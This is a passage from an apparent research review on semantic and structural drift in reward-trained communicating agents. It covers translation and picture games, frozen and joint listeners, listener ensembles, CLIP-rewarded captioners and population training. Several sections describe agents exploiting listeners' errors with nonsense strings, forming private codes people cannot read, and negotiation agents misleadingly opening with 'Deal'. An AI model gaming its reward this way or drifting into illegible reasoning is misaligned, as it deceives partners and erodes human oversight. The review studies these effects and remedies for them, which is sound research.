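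Pairs that wrote better English also translated better, so the drifted code wasn't a shorthand that the pair needed to do well. Some of the German gain may come from what the speaker learns about captions and pictures from the outside data used for the extra rewards. That can't explain all of it, since Wikipedia articles are not much like captions and the model trained on them still raised the German score by more than 2 points. Plain joint training seems to have settled on a mediocre code, one of the many that the counting argument allows.

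### How much of it is forgetting?

Lu and colleagues describe drift partly as a case of forgetting. If this is the main cause, then rehearsal should cure it. Lu and colleagues tested rehearsal by mixing the original human translations back in during the game, so that the speaker minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human text}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the pair scored 27.35 in German, about the same as with plain joint training, and the English score was 29.73, slightly above the pretrained speaker's. This strongly supports the forgetting explanation and is a further sign that the task didn't require the drift.

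The benefit did not last, however. In a follow-up on the same game, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that with longer training, the rehearsing speaker's English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The collapse was reproducible, and a larger $\alpha$ only delayed it and lowered the task score.

To see why, the researchers compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to the speaker's weights. Early in training, the cosine between them was close to zero, so a step that improved the translation neither helped nor hurt the English on average. Rehearsal works well in that situation because it can repair incidental damage without opposing the task. At the point of collapse the cosine turned negative, so steps that improved the translation now worsened the speaker's fit to human text. Forgetting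 alone would not predict this late conflict. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between TED talks and captions causes it, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

Drift also depends on how well the agents knew the language beforehand. In the artificial-language game of Lu and colleagues, the agents saw only 10 of the 3,125 objects in pretraining and began with a language score of about 65%. The number of objects was deliberately kept low because with more, the agents solved the game in the assigned language and there was no drift to study. Even from this weak start, plain joint training raised the language score, though the task score ended up higher still. This fits the model by Jacob and colleagues, in which two agents that both start out better than chance should move towards the shared language. It also suggests that results from poorly pretrained agents overstate the risk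 of drift for well-pretrained ones.

Neither translation study can settle how much the listener contributes to the drift. Both studies froze the speaker and trained the listener, but neither trained the speaker with a frozen listener. If the English had deteriorated just as much in that condition, the listener's adaptation could not have been the cause. Without that test, the fall from 27.18 to 12.38 shows how joint training affected the messages, but not how much of the effect depended on the listener's learning.

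### The same messages, read by partners and by people

BLEU compares a message with a reference text, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would understand the message. Lazaridou and colleagues measured understanding directly in their picture game by giving each speaker's messages both to its joint listener and to people. All but one of the speakers learned English from human captions, and the other learned only from the reward. The researchers don't describe training the joint listener on captions, and its text layers learned from the speaker's messages.

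The speakers differed in how much the reward could change. Fine-tuning let it change every weight of a pretrained captioner, with or without a penalty for moving away from the captioner's original word probabilities. Mixed training used human captions and the reward at the same time. In the remaining designs the captioner stayed frozen and proposed 20 captions, and the reward only trained a small network that chose one of them. One version of this chooser gave each caption a learned score, to which it could add the captioner's own preference. Another estimated, for each caption, how likely a listener would be to pick the target. These are the accuracies on the harder set of 1,000 picture pairs, where the two pictures look alike:

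| Speaker | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from nothing | 98% | 50% | +48 |
| Captioner, no reward | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 82% | 62% | +20 |
| Fine-tuned, with penalty | 79% | 69% | +10 |
| Mixed training, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | +23 |
| Mixed training, equal weights | 90% | 69% | +21 |
| Chooser with learned score | 92% | 81% | +11 |
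| The same, plus captioner's preference | 91% | 78% | +13 |
| Chooser that predicts the listener | 83% | 86% | −3 |

Each human accuracy figure is based on 400 judgements, so an accuracy of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}$, or about 2 percentage points. A difference between two speakers is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least roughly 6 points.

Fine-tuning on the reward raised the captioner's score with its partner by 5 points but lowered its score with people by 16 points.

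The table also provides evidence about forgetting. The penalty restored most of the captioner's fluency (messages averaged a log probability of −11.75, compared with −8.63 for the original captioner), yet people still scored 9 points lower than they did with the original captioner. Under mixed training with equal weights, the speaker practised on human captions throughout and stayed about as fluent, but its joint listener scored 21 points higher than people did. Loss of grammar can't account for a gap of that size. Loss of truthfulness might account for part of it, since this speaker's messages had less word overlap with the human captions than the original captioner's did.

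Joint training was harmless or even helpful when the captioner stayed frozen. All the choosers did at least as well with people as the plain captioner, and the one that predicts the listener did clearly better. Its design probably helps, because it compares a caption with each picture separately, which leaves it less room to attach arbitrary meanings to captions than a free-form score. The chooser with the learned score beat the listener-predicting chooser by 9 points with the joint listener but had no advantage over it with people.

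People have benefited from joint training in other cases too. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had a pretrained questioner and answerer talk for ten rounds about a picture that only the answerer could see. People who read the dialogues then tried to identify the picture among 16, and they found it easier with the jointly trained agents. The paper concludes that the agents had not departed from English, but the test supports the slightly weaker claim that their dialogues were informative to people. By contrast, *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) found that the meanings of its agents' words moved sharply away from human meanings after reinforcement learning in every condition tested.

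A network can interpret another network's messages better than people do even when the two weren't trained together. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model described flags in a few words, and 15 people tried to pick the right flag from each description. A GPT listener did better than the people in all three versions of the game, although it had not shared a language with the speaker beforehand. It may have been more skilled at the task, or better at interpreting descriptions from a model built like itself.

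The same could be true of the speakers in the table. But Lazaridou and colleagues also tested their speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and had never trained with them. With the fine-tuned speaker, this listener scored 63%, compared with 62% for people and 82% for the joint listener. Almost all of the joint listener's 20-point lead over people therefore came from training with the speaker rather than from being the same type of network.

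### Unfreezing one part at a time

The messages in that comparison could be ungrammatical or false as well as misleading, so the gap combines different kinds of drift. For a cleaner test, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's proposals with up to five captions that people had written for the target picture, and the speaker could only choose among them. Its messages were therefore always in English and true of the picture. Forgetting could not damage their grammar because the speaker no longer wrote them.

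The researchers then let the reward change more and more of the two agents. Each agent processed the pictures with its own copy of an image-recognition network pretrained on photographs. In most experiments, the researchers kept the listener's copy frozen during joint training to prevent additional drift. Here they unfroze the speaker's copy first, then the listener's.

| Parts that learn, besides the listener's other layers | Joint listener | People | Difference |
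|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Chooser and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Chooser and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

The difference grows by 12 points from top to bottom, and two thirds of that comes from the joint listener's improvement. The human score falls by only 4 points. If each row has 400 human judgements, as the speakers in the main comparison did, the standard error of that fall is

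$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

A fall of 4 points is about 1.9 standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each 2-point step could easily be sampling noise. The joint listener's rise of 8 points over 1,000 pairs is more than six standard errors. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the widening gap, but the evidence that people came to understand less is only suggestive. These calculations also don't cover variation between training runs, which the published figures don't include.

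Part of the gap could also arise without any private convention. The pictures are cartoon scenes, and tuning may well make an image network trained on photographs better at distinguishing them. A listener that can detect small differences between cartoons will make fewer mistakes. The same improvement in the speaker should, if anything, have led it to choose captions that help people more. Only the fall in the human score therefore points to a private convention, and that fall is the weaker part of the evidence.

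The remaining errors of a probe listener like the one Rita and colleagues used could have shown whether the speaker had started to choose more informative captions or the original listener had only adapted to the speaker.

The damage was modest. People still picked the target 88% of the time with the most adapted speaker, compared with 81% when they saw a random true caption and 87% when they saw the caption with the least word overlap with the distractor's captions. A human speaker choosing among the same captions reached 97% over 50 rounds, so a speaker had room to improve with people instead of getting slightly worse.

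### "Mike has a hat"

The "Mike has a hat" example comes from this last experiment, so a person had written the sentence as a caption for the target. The joint listener chose correctly between two pictures of Mike in a hat, which Lazaridou and colleagues attribute to a pact between the agents. They compare it to the "conceptual pacts" that psychologists have observed in conversation, where two people settle on their own name for a thing and keep using it.

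The example is clear, but a single correct choice proves little, because a listener that guesses is right half the time. The totals are better evidence. Suppose that people go wrong only when a caption fits both pictures and they have to guess. Their 12% error rate in the bottom row would then mean that about 24% of the captions were ambiguous. The joint listener was wrong in 4% of all rounds. Even if all of those errors fell among the ambiguous captions, it was right in 20 out of 24 such cases, so it must have had some information about which picture was meant.

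The listener's choice may come from a private convention with the speaker or from knowledge of how people write captions. A person is more likely to mention Mike's hat when it is large, odd or in the middle of the picture, and a listener trained on thousands of human captions can learn this. It would then have good reason to choose the picture with the more noticeable hat, even without a private convention. The private meanings that the paper suggests for the sentence are guesses. One could test them by collecting all the pairs for which the speaker chose this caption and looking for what the targets have in common.

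### Whether reward alone would do it

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) restates the usual reading of these experiments, that joint training is likely to make the agents' meanings diverge from human ones and that a fixed listener largely prevents this. The joint-listener experiments support the claim that meanings diverge. They provide little evidence about the cause, because the listener's text layers were learning in every row of the unfreezing test, and the listener was learning in every translation-game condition in which the speaker learned.

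A speaker can also drift by exploiting its listener's mistakes. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) traces semantic drift to overconfident listeners. Such a listener may assign the target a high probability after reading a strange message that would leave a sensible reader unsure. The speaker gets a high reward for the message and produces more like it, but these messages fail with other listeners. On this account, drift can happen even if the listener doesn't learn from the speaker. Listener overconfidence could explain some of the "punk" and "camping" messages, and perhaps some of the gap in the unfreezing test.

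Recent work on language models makes reward pressure look even more important. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that have no separate listener. The models write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only if the answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller prove that this reward does not limit how far the reasoning can move from human language, whereas supervised training on worked examples does.

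Having no limit on drift doesn't by itself cause it, and Sullivan and Koller point out that reinforcement learning tends to favor solutions close to the starting model. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, the reasoning of small Llama and Gemma models was harder for other models to follow after reward training than after supervised training. There was almost no difference for a Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' results for weakly pretrained agents.

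When a model reasons before answering, the same network writes the reasoning and reads it to produce the answer. Each update therefore changes both the writer and the reader, which isn't quite the same as drift with a frozen reader. If "punk" starts to appear where "child" belongs, the model can learn to treat it as "child" in the same step.

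## Training against a fixed listener

If drift comes partly from the listener learning the speaker's habits, an obvious remedy is to stop the listener from learning. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deal or No Deal?* with agents that negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own point values for the items, which add up to 10 and are hidden from the other agent. The agents exchange messages, and then each separately records the deal. Both get nothing if they fail to agree or if their records differ.

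The researchers trained a small recurrent network to imitate people, using 5,808 human negotiations. They then froze one copy and trained another with REINFORCE, using the points it won against the frozen copy as the reward. They kept one copy fixed because the language diverged from human language when they updated both. They mention this in a single sentence and published no figures or examples from those runs, so it is more a report of experience than a result. As a second safeguard, they made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. They didn't test the two safeguards separately.

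The learning agent stayed close to English. Its perplexity on human messages (roughly, the number of equally likely words it was choosing among at each step) rose only from 5.5 to 5.9. Its average score against the frozen copy rose from 5.4 points to 7.1, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because only 67% of those negotiations ended in a deal, down from 77%.

The reward-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the frozen model than on people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. Agents that also planned ahead, by simulating the rest of the conversation, would open with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. In the human transcripts, messages that open this way often come at the end of the negotiation, so the simulated partner probably accepted, but human partners found it frustrating. People could still read the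 agents' messages, but the agents had learned how one frozen network reacts to English, and people react differently. Researchers still kept training against frozen models, and *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) describes the frozen copy as a simulated user.

### What freezing removes and what it leaves

A frozen listener never learns a new usage, so the speaker's best message for an object $x$ depends only on weights that the listener already has:

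$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_m \; \rho_\phi(x \mid m)$$

Fixing the listener removes the free choice among $n!$ equally good codes. Accidents early in training can still leave the speaker stuck with a poor message, but they no longer change which message is best. Two speakers trained separately against the same listener therefore have the same best messages.

But the maximum covers every string the speaker can produce, and almost none of those strings are English. With a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) and ten tokens per message, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings. The listener learned to respond to some thousands of captions, and its responses to all other strings are a by-product of that training. If a nonsense string happens to score higher with the listener than the best English caption, the reward favours the nonsense string, and an outside reader can understand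 the messages no better than if the speaker and listener had been trained together.

### The same speakers with a joint and a fixed listener

Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers against a fixed listener. They had trained this listener on human captions, choosing for each target the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. The table compares the results on the harder picture pairs with those from joint training. "Listener" means the one that supplied the speaker's reward.

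| Speaker | Joint: listener | Joint: people | Gap | Fixed: listener | Fixed: people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with penalty | 79% | 69% | +10 | 81% | 75% | +6 |
| Mixed training, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | +23 | 80% | 68% | +12 |
| Chooser with learned score | 92% | 81% | +11 | 93% | 86% | +7 |
| Chooser that predicts the listener | 83% | 86% | −3 | 88% | 87% | +1 |

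The gap shrank by a third to a half for the first three speakers, and it was close to zero in both conditions for the chooser that predicts the listener. Under mixed training, the gap for the fixed-listener version narrowed only because the listener's accuracy fell by 14 points. People also did 3 points worse with that version, but they did 6, 5 and 1 points better with the other three speakers.

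These changes in human accuracy are small. If each figure is again based on 400 judgements, the standard error of a change is between 2.4 and 3.3 points, so none of the four changes is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. Their average is a gain of about 2 points, or 1.6 standard errors.

People scored 78% with the captioner that had no reward training. With the fine-tuned speaker, they scored 9 points lower after joint training but only 3 points lower after training with the fixed listener, which suggests that most of the loss came from the listener's learning. With the mixed-training speaker, they scored 7 points lower after joint training and 10 points lower with the fixed listener, so the listener's learning doesn't seem to explain that loss. Freezing the listener therefore didn't stop reward training from lowering scores for speakers whose captioning weights could change.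 With the two choosers, whose captioner stayed frozen, people scored above 78% in both conditions.

The speakers also exploited the fixed listener, raising its accuracy more than people's. With the jointly trained version of the mixed-training speaker, this listener and people both picked the right picture 71% of the time. When the listener supplied the reward instead, its accuracy rose to 80% while people's fell to 68%. For the chooser with the learned score, the listener gained 12 points and people gained 5. The fine-tuned speaker was an exception, since the listener gained 4 points and people gained 6.

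The comparison between joint and fixed training doesn't fully isolate the effect of freezing the listener, because the fixed listener had also learned from human captions, unlike the joint ones. Pretraining a joint listener on the same captions and then letting it keep learning would show how much of the benefit comes from freezing.

### Confidence in nonsense

Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found a much more extreme case of exploitation in *Calibrate your listeners!* Their speakers described one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a frozen listener, which had learned from captions such as "red shape". In one condition, the speaker and listener had only the 15 tokens used in the captions. In the other, they had the roughly 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2, but the listener was trained on the same captions, so it had never seen most of these tokens in use.

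The researchers then tested each speaker on new games, both with its own listener and with a held-out listener that had trained separately on the same kind of captions.

| Vocabulary | Own listener | Held-out listener | Tokens that occur in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. With the large vocabulary, the speaker referred to a red shape with strings of words such as "suppressed", "Pagan" and "Mix". Its own listener almost always identified the shape from them, even though the listener's weights were fixed before the speaker was created.

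The likely reason is that the listener's weights for "suppressed" had hardly moved from their random starting values. The listener computes a score for each picture and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so even a token with near-random weights can make it almost certain of one picture. The held-out listener started from different random weights, so it reacted differently. Even with 15 familiar tokens, accuracy was 10 points lower with the held-out listener than with the speaker's own, so some of the overfitting occurs without unfamiliar words.

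Wang and colleagues blame this overconfidence for semantic drift. They found that the listener's uncertainty was very low for nonsense. The test is partly circular, though, because the nonsense came from a speaker trained to make a single listener confident. Randomly chosen strings would better show how common such errors are.

### Several frozen listeners at once

If different listeners make different mistakes, a speaker can't exploit all of them with the same string. Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded the speaker according to the average probability that $n$ frozen listeners gave to the target $t$:

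$$\bar\rho(t \mid m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_j(t \mid m)$$

Suppose that in a game with two pictures, a nonsense string gives the target a probability of 0.95 with one listener, while an English caption gives it 0.85. A speaker trained against that listener alone will prefer the nonsense. Now add four listeners for which the nonsense is uninformative, so that each gives the target 0.5. The average for the nonsense is

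$$\frac{0.95 + 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.59$$

and the English caption wins if all five listeners give it about 0.85.

Averaging the listeners helps even if each one stays overconfident, because they agree about English but disagree about nonsense. If three of them give the target 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05, the average is again 0.59.

An ensemble of listeners makes exploits harder to find but doesn't rule them out. A string would have to fool at least four of the five listeners to beat the English caption in the first version of this example. If a random string fooled each listener independently with a probability of 0.1, about one string in 2,200 would do so, which leaves plenty of candidates for a speaker with $10^{47}$ strings to choose from. Real listeners' errors are also unlikely to be independent when the listeners share an architecture and learn from the same kind of data.

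In the experiment, the gap between training listeners and held-out listeners closed as the ensemble grew. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the captions' vocabulary, compared with 1% for a single listener. The researchers also tried using dropout to get 30 different listeners from one network. This didn't help, perhaps because all 30 shared the same weights.

The messages were still poor English. For a grey shape the speaker wrote "gray gray gray", and for a red one "rect rect rect rect", which doesn't mention the colour. The average distance between the messages and the reference captions, measured with standard word vectors, fell from 13.0 to 10.4, but the reported spreads (3.6 and 2.4) are about as large as the drop. When the researchers compared only the first word of each message, the distance barely changed. Success with held-out listeners shows that the speaker's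 code works with unfamiliar agents, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people could use it.

### Captions rewarded by CLIP

Later work used far stronger listeners. CLIP is a network that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to score how well a text matches an image. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) fine-tuned a captioner with this score as the only reward and kept CLIP frozen. A CLIP model then ranked the right picture first for 42.5% of the captions, up from 21.8% before fine-tuning. The figure for captions written by people was 29.5%.

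The captions stopped being grammatical English. One about parked planes ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn", and CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Since the listener wasn't learning, the reward alone was enough to cause severe structural drift. The translation studies didn't test a fixed listener. Captioning is a different task, but this result makes it hard to blame broken grammar mainly on the speaker and listener adapting to each other.

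The researchers repaired much of the damage by training the listener, CLIP, to judge grammar, which its original training had not required. They trained its text network to tell human captions from versions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the share of pictures ranked first fell only to 35.8%. The planes caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

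People preferred these captions to the original captioner's 49% of the time and preferred the original's 42% of the time. With 500 judgements, this 7-point difference is less than two standard errors. People more clearly preferred the new captions to those from a captioner trained to maximise CIDEr, by 51% to 31%.

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, got better results with a frozen CLIP listener. They trained a captioner to describe a picture so that CLIP could pick it out from 99 others. For a captioner first trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of images and descriptions taken from web pages, CIDEr fell from 87.2 to 55.3. This drop is weak evidence of drift, because many of the web descriptions that CIDEr compares captions against are poor. The original captioner had learned to reproduce one of them, "digital art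 selected for the #", word for word. After the reward training, it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars" instead.

People then tried to pick the target from ten similar pictures. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner, 42.8% with the human descriptions and 47.6% with the reward-trained captioner. If the researchers collected one judgement for each of the 500 sets of pictures, the reward-trained captioner's gain over the original is more than three standard errors, but its lead over the human descriptions is only about one and a half. Here, moving away from the training text made the messages more useful to people, although the change would count as semantic drift if measured by shared words.

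It isn't clear why one CLIP reward ruined the English and the other didn't. Dessì and colleagues rewarded the captioner for distinguishing the target from other pictures, and they report that this worked better than rewarding similarity alone. The two projects also used different captioners, and Dessì and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, which may have kept theirs close to its starting point.

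Even a strong listener has quirks. Dessì and colleagues' captioner and listener both used CLIP to process pictures, which might have made the listener's quirks easier for the captioner to learn. A second captioner that didn't rely on CLIP also improved, so the shared network can't fully explain the improvement. Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between frozen retrievers during training so that the captioner is less likely to overfit to one of them.

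In *Know your audience*, Singh, Ding and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained a speaker to fit its captions to one listener and not another. The two listeners were identical except that one saw the pictures in grey, and both were frozen to avoid co-adaptation. The speaker was rewarded when the listener that saw colour identified the picture and the other failed. On ordinary photographs, the share of captions with a colour word rose from 3% to 99%, and captions such as "red and white" replaced descriptions of people and bicycles.

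The difference in accuracy between the two listeners grew from almost nothing to 16 points, though both ended up less accurate than at the start. Automatic measures showed little drift, partly because most of the speaker's weights were frozen too. But a person would learn much less about the photograph from "red and white" than from the original caption.

### A reader that doesn't need grammar

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* tested whether a fixed listener could teach a small language model better English. The speaker, a 60-million-parameter model called T5-small, summarised a passage. A frozen question-answering model then had to answer a question from the summary alone. The speaker's score was

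$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE} - \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}$$

where ROUGE measures the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one, $|s|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths of the summary and the passage, and $\lambda$ sets the price of length.

With no penalty on length, the speaker copied more and more of the passage, and its summaries grew from about half the passage's length to more than 70% of it. With a high penalty, the speaker dropped words such as "the" and "of".

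Dropping function words can raise the score. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, and function words make up 40% of a summary that is half as long as the passage. Dropping them cuts the length ratio from 0.5 to 0.3, which adds 0.1 to the score, so the total still rises if ROUGE falls by less than 0.2. In a preliminary test, removing function words from whole passages had only slightly reduced the listener's performance. The tendency to drop them was much weaker when the researchers penalized text for being improbable to the listener instead of for its length, since telegraphic text is improbable as well as short.

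Grammar didn't improve in any condition. In a separate experiment, the speaker started from random weights and alternated between predicting text and playing the game. Its reward never rose, and its output turned into nonsense. These results show that training against a fixed listener puts little pressure on a speaker to write more grammatically than the listener needs. The runs were short (240 steps in the main experiment), so they don't rule out that a fixed listener could teach grammar.

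*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) tries to credit each word separately instead of giving the whole message one reward. Its listener is a model that estimates where people would look in a picture as they take in a description, so the researchers can tell which words help the search. They report that a vision-language model rewarded this way produced much better references than it did when rewarded only for the outcome. How well this works for readers will depend on how closely the estimated gaze matches real gaze.

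### What a fixed listener costs

A fixed listener's mistakes limit what the speaker can learn. Lazaridou and colleagues' listener picked the right picture for 82% of the most distinctive human captions, while people did so for 87% of the same kind of captions. A speaker that chose those captions would receive the penalty of −1 in 18% of rounds, and reinforcement learning would push it away from good descriptions that this listener misreads. If the listener can't tell a yellow hat from a green one, the speaker gets no extra reward for mentioning the colour.

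Freezing the listener also prevents the pair from forming useful conceptual pacts, such as a short name for an object that comes up often. A frozen listener can't learn a new name through its weights, so the speaker has to keep using a full description or find a short string that already works. The mixed-training speaker reached 94% accuracy with a joint listener and 80% with the fixed one. The lack of such pacts may explain part of this gap, although the listeners also differed in skill.

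Present language models can learn from text in their input even when their weights are fixed. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, speakers based on Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B play repeated rounds about the same four pictures with the game so far in the prompt. The researchers show the listener the pictures twice so that it can't rely on links between answer labels and descriptions from earlier rounds. A listener with frozen weights could therefore still pick up a private usage during a conversation, but it would lose the usage once the earlier rounds were no longer in its input. A person with the full transcript would have at least some chance of working out what the usage meant.

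Retraining a frozen listener on the speaker's messages to correct its mistakes can bring co-adaptation back. In the example with Jenny's yellow and green balls, the speaker learned to always use "Jenny has a ball" for the yellow one because the frozen listener leaned slightly towards yellow. If researchers then retrain the listener on these messages, with the true target as the correct answer, it will learn to choose yellow every time it hears that sentence. These two rounds of freezing and retraining produce the same private convention as joint training.

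The outcome depends on the labels. If they are the choices people make when they read the message, yellow and green will appear equally often after "Jenny has a ball", and the listener will go back to giving each a probability of one half. The speaker then gains nothing from the private meaning. Collecting these labels requires new human judgements whenever the speaker's language changes, and avoiding that expense was the reason for using an artificial listener.

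## Training each agent with many partners or many tasks

Freezing the listener keeps it from picking up the speaker's private usages, but also from learning anything useful. Population training lets the listeners learn and gives each agent several partners instead of one. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, took the idea from human communities. People talk to many others every day, and a private language for each of them would be very inefficient, so they share a common one even if some pairs could do better with their own.

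In most of these experiments, agents can't keep a separate code for each partner because they don't know which partner they are talking to. Suppose there are ten objects, and a speaker talks equally often to two listeners with unrelated codes. If it uses one listener's code, it always succeeds with that listener and succeeds by chance a tenth of the time with the other, for an average of 55%. It can gain the remaining 45 percentage points only if the listeners come to share a code.

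This argument implies that the group will share a code, but not that the code will be English. Any of the $n!$ perfect codes earns full reward once the whole group uses it, and a code shared by twenty agents can be as hard for an outsider to read as one shared by two. Listeners that all learn from the same speaker can also all learn to accept nonsense, whereas an ensemble of frozen listeners would keep disagreeing about it. If a population keeps using English, that is probably because its members started with it.

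### One questioner with three answerers

Agarwal and colleagues used the same kind of picture dialogue as *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which the questioner sees only the photograph's caption. After each question and answer, the questioner outputs an estimate $y_t$ of the photograph's features $y$, a list of 4,096 numbers. Both agents then receive the reward

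$$r_t = d(y_{t-1}, y) - d(y_t, y)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the estimate and the true features. An exchange earns a positive reward if it brings the estimate closer.

The training works as follows:

1. Train a questioner and an answerer separately on human dialogues, for 15 passes through the data.
2. Start three answerers from the trained answerer's weights and keep one questioner, or do the reverse.
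3. For each batch of photographs, pick one of the three at random and pair it with the single agent.
4. Let the two hold a ten-round dialogue about each photograph, then update both with REINFORCE.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary pair with the same reward. In every design they phased the reward in gradually. At first the agents practised on human dialogue for nine of the ten rounds, and this number fell to zero over ten passes through the data.

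The ordinary pair still drifted. As an example of drifted dialogue, Agarwal and colleagues give the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his". They asked 61 people to rank the dialogues of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 102 photographs, using 49 photographs to rank the questions and 53 to rank the answers. The table shows the average ranks.

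| | Human dialogue only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Coherence, judged with the questions | 2.08 | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
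| Coherence, judged with the answers | 2.09 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

People consistently ranked the single pair last, by a wide margin on every measure. The differences among the other three systems were small and mostly not significant. Ranks can't show how bad the single pair was.

The results were similar on a second measure, in which the answerer ranked 100 candidate answers to each question in the dataset. One candidate was the answer a person had given. On average, that answer ranked 5.3 before reward training, 7.1 after training as a pair, and 5.5 or 5.6 after training in a population.

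The pair's strange language gave it no advantage over the populations at the task, much as the drifted English in the translation game wasn't needed for good German. Agarwal and colleagues measured how highly the final estimate ranked the right photograph among 40,000. This score fell from round to round for the agents trained only on human dialogue, but stayed level for all three reward-trained designs. The later rounds therefore brought those designs no net benefit, and the researchers suggest this may be because recurrent networks forget earlier rounds.

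The amount of training complicates the comparison. All three designs trained for the same total time, so each of the three copies received about a third as many updates as an agent in the single pair, and less training can mean less drift. But the lone agent in each population received the full number. People ranked the lone answerer's answers at 1.84 for relevance, compared with 3.77 for the answerer in the pair. The amount of its own training can't explain that difference, but its three questioners had each changed less, which may have limited its drift. Testing a single pair after a third of the training would have helped to separate these explanations.

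All the agents also started from the same pretrained language, and the three copies had the same weights and therefore the same quirks. The experiment shows that a small group can keep a language its members already share, but it doesn't show that a group with different habits would settle on English. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test agents with unfamiliar partners, and their raters judged the dialogues without playing the game.

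### Group size alone

Agents that start without a language have none to preserve, so experiments with them test whether a larger group develops a better code. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained groups of 1, 10 and 50 pairs on two large sets of photographs, CelebA (faces) and ImageNet (objects and animals). The listener had to pick the target out of 1,024 pictures. The researchers re-paired the agents at random at every step, and each agent trained about as often as it would have in a single pair.

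They also compared training ten pairs in a population with training ten pairs separately and keeping the best one, a comparison that earlier studies had mostly left out. Both methods take about the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy on new pictures and the loss of accuracy when the researchers added different random noise to the speaker's and the listener's inputs.

| Group | Faces | ImageNet | Lost to noise, faces | Lost to noise, ImageNet |
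|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single pair | 89.0% | 96.1% | 37.9% | 18.9% |
| Best of ten single pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% | 37.6% | 14.6% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% | 38.9% | 15.2% |
| 10 pairs with imitation | 91.8% | 96.8% | 35.5% | 13.5% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% | 32.7% | 12.9% |

Increasing the population size alone did little. Ten pairs did about 2 points better than the average single pair on faces and no better on ImageNet, and 50 pairs did no better than ten. The clearest gain was in resistance to noise on ImageNet. A code that depends on both agents seeing exactly the same fine detail should work much worse when each agent sees different noise, so the populations' codes may have depended on such detail a little less. The noise hurt the best single pair most, which Chaabouni and colleagues attributed to its code being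 too specialised for the training task.

The population scores are averages over many pairings of speakers and listeners from the same group, so the agents within each group did develop a shared language, as the argument from cost predicts. The averages don't include pairings across groups, and a listener might do no better with a speaker from another group than with any other speaker it hasn't trained with.

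In the imitation condition, the researchers periodically interrupted the game, sampled several speakers, and picked the one with the best recent accuracy. The other sampled speakers then learned to reproduce its messages word for word. This improved accuracy and resistance to noise on both datasets, and with 50 pairs it raised accuracy on faces by 2.1 points. Averaging the listeners' probabilities at test time added another 0.1 to 0.4 points by changing how the group decodes a message, without changing the language.

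Chaabouni and colleagues also taught new listeners the language of up to five frozen speakers from each group. On faces, new listeners did better with a population's language than with a single pair's, though when they had to pick out the target, they did better with the language of ten pairs than of 50. On ImageNet, using a population gave no consistent gain. Imitation helped new listeners learn to pick out the target on both datasets.

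### Fast speakers and slow listeners

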